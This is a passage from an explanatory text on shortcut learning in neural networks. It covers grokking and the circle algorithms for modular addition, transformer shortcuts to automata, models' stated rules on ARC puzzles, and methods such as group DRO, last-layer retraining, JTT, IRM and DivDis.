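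*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. A quick check is whether swapping two concept values turns one fitting reading into another. If it does, the concepts are ambiguous, but they can be ambiguous even if no such swap works. For example, a rule might give the remainder when c₁ − c₂ is divided by 3. Swapping any two of the values 0, 1 and 2 changes some answers, but adding 1 to every value, with 2 becoming 0, changes none.

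Designers can also remove shortcuts by training on several tasks that share concepts. Marconato and colleagues did this in 2023 with sums and products of digits. One system's F₁ score for concepts, which combines precision and recall, was 0% after training on sums alone, 37.6% on products alone, and 99.8% on both.

The choice of examples still matters. Reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4 leaves both their sum and their product unchanged, so adding products to the sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2 would not determine all four digits, although Marconato and colleagues' survey states that it would. A third label for whether the first digit is larger than the second would resolve this.

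Real tasks have many more concepts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues trained a system on driving scenes with 21 concepts. It scored 71.4% on choosing actions but 39.4% on identifying the concepts. Adding concept labels to the training data raised the concept score to 60.5% but lowered the action score to 68.2%.

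## Looking inside learned solutions

The neuro-symbolic systems just described could give the right answers while getting the underlying concepts wrong. Researchers could see this because those systems represent each concept explicitly. Ordinary networks don't, so researchers have to trace the calculation through the weights and internal activity, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. Its most complete results come from very simple tasks.

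### From memorising to calculating

Modular addition works like a clock, which starts again after reaching a fixed number. With a modulus of 7, for example, 5 + 4 = 2, because 9 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 2.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on tables of such operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to get the answers right. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

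The delay grows quickly as the training data shrink. On a table of ways to combine permutations of five objects, 25–30% of the entries was close to the minimum for training. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median training time by 40–50%. Networks did not grok some operations within the time allowed. For x³ + xy² + y, they only memorised the training entries, even when trained on as much as 95% of the table.

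The held-out half of the table is an i.i.d. test, and a network that has only memorised the training half fails it, so memorising is overfitting rather than a shortcut. But grokking still shows that training data can leave the solution undetermined. The memorised entries and the general rule both fit the training half, and the network moved from the first to the second without seeing new data.

### The algorithm in the weights

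In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a one-layer transformer had learned after training on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles.

With a modulus of 7, neighbouring numbers are 360/7 = 51.4° apart, so 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2.

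The network stores each position as a sine and a cosine, and combines them using the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c to the sum a + b the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer scores 1, but on a single circle its neighbours come close. They score 0.62 with a modulus of 7 and 0.998 with a modulus of 113. The network therefore uses several circles with different spacings and adds up the scores. The table shows this for 5 + 4 with a modulus of 7, where consecutive numbers are one, two or three places apart.

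| Possible answer | One place | Two places | Three places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The network with a modulus of 113 used five circles, with spacings of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places.

To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five circles from the network's output greatly increased its loss. Removing everything except the five circles lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 mostly followed a single circle, and replacing their activity with simple formulas raised the loss by only 3%. These results are much stronger evidence than a pattern in the weights alone, because the account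 correctly predicted the effect of each removal.

Knowing the algorithm also let them follow its growth. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did using only the five circles, and how well it did on the training data without the circles. For the first 1,400 steps the network memorised. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 it built the right algorithm, relying more and more on the circles, although its training and test losses barely changed. The test loss fell suddenly only after step 9,400, as the memorised part faded away.

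Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, seems to have driven the change. The memorised table needs larger weights than the algorithm, so when both fit the training data, weight decay favours the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, so weight decay can't be the only possible cause. It also doesn't always favour the intended solution, because it favours a shortcut when the shortcut can fit most of the data with small weights, as one based on a large cue can.

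Other kinds of network can learn similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating network grokked modular addition on pictures and combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks trained on modular addition learn a different algorithm. They compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was fixed, using a modulus of 59. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. The standard network added angles, which they call the clock algorithm. This requires multiplying sines and cosines, which attention helps with. The network with fixed attention used a method they call the pizza algorithm.

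The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The score for an answer c becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The new first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is near the centre and every answer gets a score close to zero. On the first circle with a modulus of 7, the right answer to 5 + 4 scores 0.90, but the right answer to 5 + 1 scores only 0.22. A second circle helps because it places consecutive numbers two places apart, which gives the right answer to 5 + 1 a score of 0.90.

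This weakness revealed the pizza algorithm, because the network's confidence in the right answer depended on the difference between the two numbers, which the clock algorithm does not predict. When Zhong and colleagues left the network only one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its outputs, and the clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had considered only the clock algorithm might have taken 75% as a reasonably good fit, so a good fit is not enough to establish which algorithm a network uses.

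Networks switch sharply between the clock and pizza algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention change. Some run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others don't use circles at all. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes similar variety in earlier work but argues that one abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits. How many algorithms there are depends partly on how finely we distinguish them, since the clock and the pizza both place numbers on circles and end by comparing the same angles.

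If two networks answer all 3,481 possible sums correctly, testing their answers cannot show whether each uses the clock or the pizza algorithm. Neither algorithm is a shortcut, because both give the correct answer for every sum. An algorithm found by inspecting one network may therefore not describe another that was trained on the same data and gives the same answers.

### Fewer steps, and failures on unfamiliar counts

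Transformers have a fixed number of layers, yet they can learn tasks that seem to need one step for every item in a long input. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this with automata, simple machines with a fixed set of states. Each input symbol determines how the machine's state changes. For instance, a parity machine has two states, odd and even, and switches between them whenever it reads a 1.

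The obvious method is to process the symbols one at a time, as a recurrent network does. But the combined effect of two neighbouring symbols is also a rule for changing the state, so a network can combine many pairs at once. Eight symbols become four combined rules, then two, then one, which takes three rounds instead of eight steps. A hundred symbols take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can exactly reproduce any such machine in this way, with a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the input length. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for any length. A single layer can handle parity by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd or even.

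They call any solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the input. Such a shortcut takes fewer steps of computation and can be right on every input. The failures appeared when they trained real networks.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols from 19 different machines. For every machine, the best of 20 runs scored over 99% on new sequences of the same kind, although training was unstable and many runs did worse. There are far too many possible sequences to memorise, so the networks must have learned something general. But accuracy on parity fell when 1s were more or less common than in training, and it fell sharply on longer sequences. Recurrent networks stayed at 100% in both tests.

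A likely explanation is that the transformers counted the 1s but had to learn separately whether each count was odd or even. In training, half of the symbols were 1s on average. Fewer than one in a billion such sequences contains 80 or more 1s, and the networks trained on at most a million, so they would have had no chance to learn that 83 is odd. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy was lower on sequences with unfamiliar numbers of 1s.

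Counting can be a shortcut in both senses of the word. It is a legitimate way to save steps, but it makes the answer depend on the count, and the training data cover only some counts. A network that has learned only those counts will pass an i.i.d. test but fail on a shifted one.

The evidence for counting comes mostly from these failures, because Liu and colleagues could interpret only a few of the simple networks. One of these tracked a position on a line with a wall at each end. Some of its attention heads located the most recent contact with a wall, as in the solution Liu and colleagues had constructed by hand. They did not claim that the other networks used their constructions.

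They also restored the step-by-step method by training transformers to write down each state before computing the next and to attend mainly to recent symbols. These networks stayed accurate on shifted and longer sequences, but they lost the speed of working in parallel.

### Is deep learning a search for programs?

The examples so far suggest that trained networks can contain something like a program. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a January 2026 essay by Zach Furman, proposes that this is why deep learning works in general. Furman defines a program as a solution built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. He hypothesises that training searches a very broad space of such solutions and favours the simple ones, which would make it a practical relative of Solomonoff induction, the theoretical method that gives shorter programs more weight.

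Furman's two main examples are grokking and InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied in 2020. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads and gets its strongest inputs from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. A neuron for cars similarly combines inputs from neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies. The network reuses its simplest detectors, such as those for edges, across many categories, much as a programmer reuses a function.

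Furman grants that clean cases like these are rare and adds three indirect arguments:

- **Size:** Approximating an arbitrary function of a million pixels would take an impossibly large network. Real networks manage with far fewer weights, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Building large operations out of small ones would provide it.
- **Generalisation:** The same network can learn real labels and generalise, or memorise random ones. A preference for simple programs would explain this, because real labels have a simple explanation and random labels don't.
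- **Convergence:** Networks with different designs often develop similar internal representations, as if they had found the same few good solutions.

The hypothesis fits a lot of evidence, but other explanations fit the same evidence. For example, any bias towards simple functions would explain the difference between real and random labels, whether or not the network contains anything like a program. The argument from convergence is also hard to reconcile with the clock and pizza results, in which small changes in design led to different algorithms. Furman allows for this by suggesting that networks may converge on a family of related programs instead of a single one.

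Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not protect against shortcuts. As in the bibliography task, the shortest program that fits can be a shortcut, and a learner very good at finding short programs would find that shortcut more reliably.

### Two gaps and several objections

Furman admits two large gaps in the essay. Researchers have not agreed on how to read a program off a set of weights. The program must have something to do with the network's mechanism, and not only the function it computes, because a memorised table and the circle algorithm can give the same answer to every sum. But programs are discrete, while weights vary continuously. We could gradually change the weights of a network that runs one program into those of a network that runs another, with no obvious point at which the program changed. Furman hopes that singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, will help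 because it studies directions in which the weights can change without affecting the output.

The other gap is how the search works. Exact Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and known approximations take exponential time. Gradient descent uses only information about how the loss changes near the current weights, so it is unclear how it could find good programs so quickly. Furman speculates that simple programs are steps toward more complex ones, which would let training build a solution in stages.

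In the comments, one reader gave an example of a short program that gradient descent finds very hard to learn. Suppose the input has n bits and the label says whether the number of 1s among some k of them is odd. A program for this fits on one line, but training takes close to n^k steps, which is ten billion for n = 100 and k = 5. Furman agreed that there is a substantial gap and added the example of pseudorandom functions. A network's weights can represent these functions, but gradient descent could not find them in a reasonable time without breaking modern cryptography. So training doesn't find the shortest program in general. At most, it finds short programs of certain kinds, which nobody has specified precisely.

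Another commenter argued that a network is already a program, so the claim must be that networks learn simple functions. Furman replied that two networks can compute the same function and still change differently under further training, so the mechanism matters. The commenter also pointed out that architecture and training data affect how well networks generalise, which would be surprising if one universal preference for simplicity explained everything.

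After some clarification, a third commenter, with a doctorate from a program-synthesis lab, found the essay's hypothesis almost obvious, but expected networks to resemble biological systems, with many separate modules and many fragile connections between them. On this view, networks would find fairly simple solutions, but not the simplest. That seems to fit the evidence from shortcuts and repeated runs better than a strict analogy with Solomonoff induction does.

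### Why most networks look messy

Most trained networks look far messier than the one that learned modular addition. Furman takes this objection seriously and replies by comparing interpretability researchers to neuroscientists studying the chip in an old games console. If the neuroscientists could only probe individual transistors, they might find one that helped to compute the score, draw a character and play a sound. They would probably fail to understand the chip, even though it runs programs. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things could likewise mean that a network's program is organised at a level other than individual neurons.

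On this account, InceptionV1 and the modular-addition network are unusual only in being easy to interpret. Furman suggests that constraints on their design or training, such as an image network's sparse connections or heavy weight decay, forced the programs they learned to be simple.

This reply makes the hypothesis hard to test. If clean networks support it and messy networks don't count against it, it is testable only if some other observation could refute it. Readable neurons would not be enough to confirm it either, because the algorithm depends on how thousands of neurons interact, which can't be learned just from knowing what each one does.

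### Asking a model for its rule

We can also ask a language model what rule it is using. ARC, a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, suits this approach because each puzzle has a rule to find. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle is in effect a problem in programming by example, and as usual in such problems, several rules may fit the examples.

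*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025; revised October 2026) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles covering 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". The models received each puzzle either as an image or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. They had to return the finished grid and state their rule. The researchers judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fits the examples, or one that does not fit them.

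In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the digit for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example but gave the wrong grid in the test. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed listing the rarest digits in order and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

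The table covers the models at medium reasoning effort with access to Python. The last four columns divide the correct grids by the kind of rule that came with them.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
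| o3, images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| People, images | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

With text inputs, o3 produced slightly more correct grids than people did, but about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy overstates how well the models grasp the intended concepts.

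The comparison with people is weaker than it looks. Nearly a fifth of their rules were unclear or missing. If all of these were unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be about 26%, almost the same as for o3. That assumption is extreme, but the true gap could well be smaller than reported. People also saw only images, without the digits that could have misled them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they had to work from the text.

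With images, by contrast, the models often stated the intended rule but failed to draw the correct grid. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the intended rule on 23.5% of the puzzles but a correct grid on only 5.8%, compared with 40.0% and 29.2% for o3. Many of these failures came from misreading the image, such as getting the size of the grid wrong. Accuracy on images therefore understates how often the models found the intended rule. The image rows for Gemini and Claude cover only about 30 correct grids each, so their shares of unintended and wrong rules are very uncertain. All three models are also well behind current ones.

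### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

Beger and colleagues found that the models' stated rules matched the accompanying grids in 92–98% of the cases they could judge, whether or not the grid was correct. They take this as evidence that the rules reflect the models' reasoning.

A model's stated rule is fairly weak evidence of how it found the answer. Many rules produce the same grid, which is also why one example can't identify a program, so a model could find the answer in one way and then describe another rule that fits it. The stated rules also varied between runs. When o3 tried 48 of the text puzzles three times each without Python, it was consistently right or consistently wrong on 81.3% of them, but its rule fell into the same category all three times on only 54.3%. o3 may have solved the puzzles differently each time, or used one method and described it differently. The human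 judges also add some noise, since two of them agreed on about 85% of rules.

The modular addition studies had a better test, because researchers could remove part of the supposed algorithm and see whether the answers changed. The nearest equivalent for a stated rule is to give the model a new grid where the stated and intended rules give different answers, and see which rule it follows.

A small experiment by Beger and colleagues comes close to this. Many of the unintended rules depended on the digits used to represent colours, so the team replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "!" and "&" and tested GPT-5.2 on the original ARC puzzles. Its accuracy over two runs was 77.2% and 80.8% with digits, but 63.2% and 67.1% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, accuracy fell from about 23% to about 15%. The symbols carry the same information about the colours, so something about the digits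 must have helped. The model may have used their numerical order, as some of the stated rules did. It may also just have had much more practice with grids of digits, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

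## Trials of methods for steering neural networks

When several rules fit the training data, a designer who wants the network to learn a particular one has to add something, such as extra labels, more varied data or a different loss. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, but their success often depends more on what the designer already knows about the shortcut than on the choice of method.

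### Birds on the wrong background

Many of these trials use Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forests, lakes or oceans. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull, or a landbird. In training, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background.

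| Group | Training pictures | Answer from the background alone |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | right |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | wrong |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | right |

A rule that uses only the background scores 95% on these pictures overall but 0% on two of the four groups. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a classifier does worst.

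In the test set and the validation set (the held-out data for choosing a method's settings), each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water. This makes the rare groups large enough to measure. It also gives designers an advantage they would seldom have in practice, as Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge, because most people would split off validation data from the same skewed collection as the training data.

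Many of the same trials also use two other datasets, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the shortcut is the link between negation words and contradiction.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of the worst group:

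max over groups g of (average loss on group g)

For example, a rule that recognises birds but makes mistakes on 10% of every group has a higher average error than the background rule, 10% against 5%. But the background rule's worst-group error is 100%, so group DRO would favour the bird rule. Group DRO requires the designer to label the group of every training example, which for Waterbirds means labelling the background as well as the bird.

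The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step, it takes an example from one group and multiplies that group's weight by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1 and adjusts the network in proportion to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence over training.

Large networks can memorise every training picture, including the 240 birds on the wrong background. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, so group DRO has almost nothing to correct. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs something to prevent memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights or stopping the training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test data.

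| Settings | Waterbirds, ordinary training | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary training | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

The same restrictions make ordinary training worse, because a network that can't memorise all its training data gets the lowest average loss by fitting the common groups better than the rare ones.

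Models trained with group DRO still generalise less well on small groups. With the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 points for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

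A simpler method is to draw examples from every group equally often. After similar tuning, this method reached 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

Group DRO can work with imperfect group labels. In one CelebA experiment, the researchers replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training. But lipstick is closely associated with gender in these pictures, so the researchers still had a good idea of what the shortcut was.

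### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier computes weighted sums of the features that the earlier layers extract. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, left the earlier layers alone. Their method, deep feature reweighting, has two stages:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
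2. Discard the last layer and fit a new one to a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.

The second stage is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method that takes little computing time. A penalty sets many of the new weights to zero, which removes features that don't help on the balanced data.

This can work only if the earlier layers already extract the core cue. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations between bird and background, then tested each network on ordinary pictures and on pictures with a plain grey background.

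| Training birds on the matching background | Worst group, ordinary pictures | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

The network in the bottom row was given no birds on the wrong background in this training, yet it classified almost all the birds correctly when there was no background. It had the features it needed, but the background had more influence on its output, which explains why a new last layer can help so much.

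These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so the useful features may have come from that training. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained smaller networks from scratch on pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a simple handwritten digit above a harder image. When the digit always predicted the label, the networks relied on it completely and scored 0% on the worst group. If the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, the researchers could still recover that cue from the networks' features. If it was a car or a truck, they could recover the cue well only when the simple digit had sometimes not matched the label in training.

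So a network sometimes represents a cue that its answers don't depend on. Gradient starvation may therefore describe the car-and-truck case better than the Waterbirds case.

This method is less effective against reliance on texture. Retraining the last layer of a ResNet-50 on the repainted ImageNet pictures raised its share of shape answers from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%. The method also needs a small balanced dataset, as *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) notes, and building one requires knowing the shortcut.

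### Learning from early mistakes

If nobody has labelled the groups, the network's mistakes may reveal the exceptions. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) used this idea in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). They train a network briefly, list the training examples it gets wrong, and train a second network on data that repeat each listed example many times. The first network's training must stop early, because a network that has memorised the data makes no mistakes on them.

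On Waterbirds, the list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. The paper's figures imply that the list had about 260 pictures, and that more than half showed waterbirds on water, whose background matches the correct label. The first network probably misclassified these waterbirds on water because only 23% of the training set are waterbirds. Removing them from the list lowered the second network's worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT seems to work partly by correcting the imbalance between waterbirds and landbirds.

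Other evidence suggests that class imbalance is part of the problem. Liu and colleagues note that on CivilComments, a dataset of toxic and harmless online comments, balancing the labels alone does about as well as group DRO. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also cites evidence that balancing the classes before ordinary training can improve results for the worst group.

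Kirichenko and colleagues compared several of these methods, using published results for some. The table shows worst-group accuracy. The balanced-subset method keeps every example from the smallest group and the same number from each other group, then trains the network in the ordinary way.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
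| JTT | choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% |
| Balanced subset | training and choosing settings | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | last layer and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |
| Group DRO | training and choosing settings | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |

For Waterbirds, the balanced subset has only 4 × 56 = 224 pictures, which means discarding 95% of the training data. Training on this subset raised worst-group accuracy by about 14 points, which is strong evidence that the discarded pictures had led the network to rely on the background.

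These gains usually come with lower average accuracy, as expected when a shortcut improves the i.i.d. score. On Waterbirds, average accuracy weighted to match the training set fell from 98.1% with ordinary training to 94.2% with last-layer retraining and 93.5% with group DRO.

### Comparing several environments

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced IRM, a method that is meant to avoid unknown shortcuts by using data from several places or periods. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country are on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. The paper argues that shuffling all the data together destroys this information, so IRM keeps each source separate as an "environment". It searches for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is best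 in every environment.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on Colored MNIST, in which a network has to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The labels were deliberately reversed for 25% of the digits, so the best rule based on shape is right 75% of the time. Each digit was coloured red or green, and the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

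Minimising the worst environment's loss would not help here, because colour is a better predictor than shape in both training environments. IRM instead adds a penalty. In its practical form, it minimises the total, over all environments, of

loss + λ × (slope of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1)²

where w is a number that multiplies the model's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The slope is zero only if making every output slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss.

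Suppose each label, colour and shape is coded as +1 or −1, the loss is squared error, and the model's output is k times the colour. If the colour is right with probability p, the slope of the loss is zero when k = 2p − 1, which is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, so no single k makes the slope zero in both. If the output is k times the shape instead, k = 0.5 makes the slope zero in both environments, because shape is right 75% of the time in each. The penalty therefore favours shape.

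| Method | Accuracy, training environments | Accuracy, test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) achieved most of the accuracy possible from shape alone, even though nobody had specified that colour should be ignored. Removing the colour worked slightly better, but that requires knowing that colour is the problem.

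### When the invariance penalty fails

A small change to this example causes the practical version of IRM to fail. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a case where shape predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and colour does so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. The intended model, which uses only shape, has zero slope in both environments, but so does another model that also uses colour. The second model's prediction follows the shape, with an output of size 0.956 when colour agrees with shape and 0.294 when it disagrees. This model has a lower training loss than the shape-only model, so the practical version of IRM selects it.

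If colour then gives the right answer only 10% of the time, this model's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the ordinarily trained model and 0.18 for the shape-only model. All three still give the same yes-or-no answers, so the higher losses come from their confidence, not from lower accuracy.

More environments of this kind would not help. For any fixed model, the slope changes linearly with the reliability of the colour, so a slope that is zero at two values is zero at all of them. The penalty fails because it measures only the effect of multiplying every output by the same number. This model would not satisfy the original IRM principle, which covers every possible way of turning the representation into an answer.

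Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove more general limits. They consider data that mix stable features with features whose relation to the label varies between environments. If the mixture is linear, the best solution under IRM ignores the varying features when there are more environments than varying features, but relies on some of them when there are fewer. Photographs contain many features that might vary, and few datasets come from as many distinct sources.

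For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a model that satisfies the IRM objective almost perfectly and closely matches the intended solution in the training environments. In sufficiently different environments, however, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and its accuracy is close to zero if the varying correlations reverse there. The proof doesn't show that training would find this model, but it does show that a low penalty in training can't guarantee that a model has learned the intended rule.

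In an independent trial, *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original IRM code on another coloured-digit task, dividing the data into environments in two ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although training on grey digits worked perfectly.

### Training models to disagree

A designer can train several models that fit the data in different ways and then choose one, instead of trying to find the intended solution directly. Some shortcuts appear with every random seed, so changing only the seed may not produce enough variety. These methods therefore explicitly reward differences between the models.

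Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a set of similar models together. They calculate how each model's output would respond to a small change in each part of the input, and penalise pairs of models that respond to the same parts. If one model relies on the background in a photo of a bird, the penalty pushes another to rely on the bird.

D-BAT, a method from 2022, trains models one after another. Each new model must fit the labelled training data but disagree with the earlier models on unlabelled data from another setting.

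DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), also uses unlabelled data. It trains one network with several output layers, or heads, by minimising

loss on labelled data + λ₁ × mutual information between heads + λ₂ × a regularising term

The mutual information measures how much one head's answers on the unlabelled data reveal about another's. The regularising term keeps heads from differing in useless ways, such as when one gives the same answer to every input.

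DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the cues are less strongly correlated than in the training set. Suppose the unlabelled pictures show both kinds of bird equally often on land and water. A head that uses the background and a head that uses the bird would agree on half of the pictures, and their predictions would have zero mutual information. If the unlabelled pictures had the same 95% correlation as the training set, the two heads would usually agree, and the penalty would discourage this useful pair.

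The designer then labels a few of the pictures on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Labels for pictures on which the heads agree would not help the designer choose between them. With two heads and two possible answers, exactly one head is right about each disputed picture. If the intended head is right about 90% of them, a designer with five labels will choose it more than 99% of the time.

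The designer can't avoid this step, because both heads fit the training data and would pass an i.i.d. test. If the shortcut scores higher on that test, choosing by score would select the wrong head. Teney and colleagues point out that, in general, o.o.d. generalisation needs information beyond i.i.d. examples, such as several environments or counterfactual examples.

### Hints about where to look

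Designers can also use their knowledge of which part of the input matters. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) describes PrimeNet, a method in which a small network makes a rough prediction from that part alone. The main network receives this prediction together with the full input. The rough prediction is easy to use, so it acts as a shortcut based on the part that matters.

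In a photograph, the important part might be the main object, which software can cut out automatically. For a self-driving car, it might be the latest camera image. A network that learns to drive by imitating people can do well in training by repeating its previous action, because people usually drive smoothly. A car controlled by such a network may stop at a red light and stay there after the light turns green. Wen and colleagues report that PrimeNet did better than several popular alternatives at image classification, robot control and simulated driving.

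One of their smaller experiments shows that a hint can be powerful. The functions 1.5x⁵ + 2x and 1.5x⁴ + 2x are close between 0 and 1, but at x = 2 they give 52 and 28. The researchers trained networks on noisy points from the first function with x between 0 and 1, and tested them with x between 1 and 2. Each network received x and a hint.

| Hint | Typical error against the x⁵ function | Typical error against the x⁴ function |
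|---|---|---|
| None | 18.13 | 8.84 |
| x⁵ | 0.24 | 9.08 |
| x⁴ | 9.06 | 0.26 |

The training labels always came from the x⁵ function, but the network given the x⁴ hint learned the x⁴ function. A hint can therefore determine how a network generalises, but a wrong hint steers the network just as effectively as a right one, and neither the training error nor an i.i.d. test would reveal the mistake.

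### How much of the success comes from tuning?

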